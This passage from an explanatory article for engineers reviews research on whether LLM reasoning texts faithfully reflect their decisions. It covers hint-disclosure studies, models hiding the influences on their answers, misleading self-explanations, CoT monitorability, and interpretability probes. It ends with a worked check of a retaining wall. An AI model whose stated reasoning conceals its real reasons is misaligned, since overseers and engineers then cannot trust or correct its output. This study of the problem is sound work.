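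Young repeated the test on 12 models with public weights, using 498 questions and more than 40,000 runs. Disclosure rates ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent, and larger models did not reliably disclose more. DeepSeek-R1 reached 74.8 per cent, almost twice the earlier figure. Young attributes the difference partly to more explicit hints and a broader definition of disclosure, and the model may also have changed.

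The results also depend heavily on how the explanations are judged. One hint said that a Stanford professor favoured the wrong answer. According to one automated judge, the models disclosed this hint in 54 per cent of the cases where it had influenced their answers. A second procedure, which began by searching the text for key phrases, put the figure at 97 per cent for the same responses. A single percentage from such a study is therefore a poor basis for approving or rejecting a model. Barez and colleagues also cite a warning that hint tests can exaggerate unfaithfulness, though they think any notable amount is dangerous.

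Using a rough keyword search, Young found that the models mentioned the hint in about 87.5 per cent of their reasoning texts but only 28.6 per cent of their final answers. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93 per cent of its reasoning texts and none of its answers. An engineer who reads only the answer, or whose software hides the reasoning, would miss most of these mentions.

Hints in engineering work will often be less obvious than a professor's opinion. A model may find the client's preferred width in a project file retrieved with a software tool. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) reports that, in tests on 15 models, the reasoning was more likely to include an intention to follow a preference when the user had typed it than when a tool had returned it. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports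 that unfaithful reasoning also occurs without a planted hint. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions but justifies it with different reasoning each time. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful, but not perfectly so.

### The case that stated reasoning is still informative

A text can omit some causes and still tell the reader a good deal. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked whether a model's explanation of one answer helps an observer predict its answer to a similar question. For example, a model might decide that a patient has heart disease and explain why, and the observer would then predict its decision about a patient who differs in age. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

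gain = (*A*₁ − *A*₀) / (1 − *A*₀)

Here *A*₀ is the observer's accuracy without the explanation and *A*₁ is the accuracy with it. If the explanation raised accuracy from 70 to 79 per cent, the gain would be 0.09/0.30, or 30 per cent.

Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions, the gain from explanations ranged from 11 to 37 per cent. A model's own explanations also helped more than those of other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger, which suggests that a model's explanations contain some information about how it decides. However, the observers were LLMs and the tasks were yes-or-no decisions about matters such as disease and income, so the result may not apply to an engineer reading a design.

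Between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations were so misleading that all five observers predicted wrongly. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue into four men or swerve into four women. It chose to continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. A reader who believed the stated principle would have predicted that it would continue again. An engineer could run the same kind of test by changing one fact in the brief, such as the client's preferred width, and checking whether the design changes in a way that the stated reasons don't explain.

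A model's written reasoning seems most trustworthy when the model has to write it out to reach the answer. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) tested eleven models with hints that took several steps to decode. When the models needed written working to decode a hint, they seldom followed it without mentioning it. Most also tended to write out the steps even when they didn't need to. This is encouraging for a long structural calculation, but less so for a simple preference, such as rounding down to 2.0 metres, which needs no working.

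Models can solve a growing range of problems without writing anything down. Gould and Ward (2026), in *Think Fast*, estimate that GPT-5.5, with no written steps, can answer half of the questions that take a person about three minutes, and that the length of questions models can answer with this success rate has doubled roughly every year. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that the reasoning of the company's newest model was harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

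An engineer cannot easily look up how faithfully a given model's explanations reflect its reasoning. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, argue that no single test is enough. Giving a model hints can reveal reasons that it made up afterwards. Altering or deleting reasoning steps shows whether the answer depends on them, and rewording the text shows whether its exact phrasing carries hidden information. Davies and Bearman examined what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had disclosed by mid-October 2026 and found that none reported a comprehensive set of such tests.

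### What research on internal workings can offer

Researchers can also try to read a model's internal state directly. While an LLM processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can train a small model, called a probe, to detect one thing in these activations. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) reviews research finding that probes can often identify the answer an LLM will give before it has written any reasoning. Other tools break activations into recognisable features, such as "bridge" or "uncertainty", or translate them into sentences.

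With such tools, developers can sometimes show that a model did not use the method it described, as in the 36 + 59 example. Investigators have also used the tools to help uncover habits or secrets that other researchers had deliberately trained into a model. A maker could use them to look for a suspected fault before release and include the results in a safety case.

Ordinary faults have proved harder to explain. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) collected unexpected behaviour that nobody had planted. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misread a line of code that picks a random number, giving the range as 2 to 9 instead of 2 to 11 in 26 of 30 attempts. After the researchers renamed the code's two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake once in 30 attempts, so the names had misled it.

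The researchers then gave another AI system the original conversation and asked it to predict whether such changes would alter the behaviour. Three tools for reading activations did not improve its predictions, although all three had helped with planted faults. The tools usually detected both the relevant feature and the behaviour, but one tool's output identified the feature as the cause of the behaviour for only 0.6 per cent of the changes that had an effect. The study covered two fairly small models and did not let the system alter the activations, so better methods may exist.

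By late 2026, this research could help a specialist investigate a particular suspicion, but it could not list everything a model's output depends on or certify that no dangerous rule remained. The specialist would also need access to the model's internals, which the makers of most commercial LLMs do not give to customers. Renaming the inputs and running the model again required no such access and gave a clearer answer.

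### Explanations and calculations

An engineer can rarely confirm that an explanation matches how the system works, so she can treat it as a source of ideas to test. If a heat map highlights the rust in a photo of a culvert, she can edit out the rust and see whether the grade changes. If an LLM gives soft clay as the reason for its choice of foundation, she can change the clay to gravel and see whether the choice changes.

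A calculation is different, because she can check it without knowing how the model produced it. Suppose an LLM proposes a retaining wall 4 metres high and checks whether it will slide. It takes a pressure coefficient of ⅓ and a soil weight of 18 kilonewtons per cubic metre, so the soil pushes on each metre of wall with

½ × ⅓ × 18 × 4² = 48 kilonewtons

The wall and the soil resting on its base weigh 150 kilonewtons per metre, and the friction coefficient is 0.5, so friction can resist 75 kilonewtons per metre. Dividing that by the sliding force of 48 gives a safety factor of about 1.56, just above the 1.5 that the engineer requires. She can compare the soil weight with the laboratory report, derive the coefficient from the soil's measured strength, and redo the arithmetic.

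She must also look for missing lines. This calculation assumes that water drains away from behind the wall. If the drain blocks and water rises to the top, the water pushes on the wall with about 78 kilonewtons. The soil, now partly buoyant, adds about 27 kilonewtons if it weighs 20 kilonewtons per cubic metre when saturated. The safety factor against sliding falls to about 0.71, so the wall slides.

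The LLM may have added a claim that drainage is adequate because the backfill is gravel. The engineer has to check this by finding the gravel and the drain on the drawings and making sure the water has an outlet, because arithmetic can't confirm it.
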